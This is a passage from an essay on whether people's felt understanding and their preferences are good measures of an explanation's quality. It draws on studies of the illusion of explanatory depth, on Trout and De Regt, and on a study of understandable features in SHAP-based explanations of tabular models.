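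The loan experiment fits this account only loosely. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lost confidence when they tried to explain something, but in the online group, writing an explanation made no significant difference. Ratings there dropped only after people learned how many questions they had got wrong. Even that drop need not be due entirely to an illusion of understanding. A rating of 4 meant that a person thought she understood the relative importance of the inputs, and only a 7 covered interactions between them, so someone could have been right to give herself a 4 and still have failed to predict the model's outputs. Some people may have known which inputs mattered most and been surprised by how little they could do with that knowledge.

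Even if people rate their understanding lower after writing an explanation, they may not have discovered a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion of understanding, so trying to explain may make people more modest in general.

The philosopher J. D. Trout had already argued that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence of a good explanation. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that we could have predicted it. Both scientists and laypeople still take the feeling as a sign of a correct explanation. In *Start Making Sense*, Trout cites the medieval theory that foul air caused disease, which gave people the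 same satisfaction the microbial theory gives them now.

De Regt replied to Trout by defending a practical notion of understanding, as the ability to see a theory's consequences without calculating. Other people can check whether someone has this skill, so evidence that people misjudge their own understanding doesn't count against the notion. That evidence is still a reason not to judge an explanation by asking people whether it helped them.

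Asking people which explanation they prefer has much the same weakness. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked people how well they understood possible inputs to a model. They then trained some models on inputs chosen for being both informative and easy to understand, and others on inputs chosen only for being informative. When people compared short written explanations based on each model's SHAP scores, they chose the ones with understandable inputs more often than chance. When people rated the explanations separately, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Understandable inputs probably do help, as Strevens's idea of grasp suggests, but participants in this experiment didn't have to predict what a model would do.
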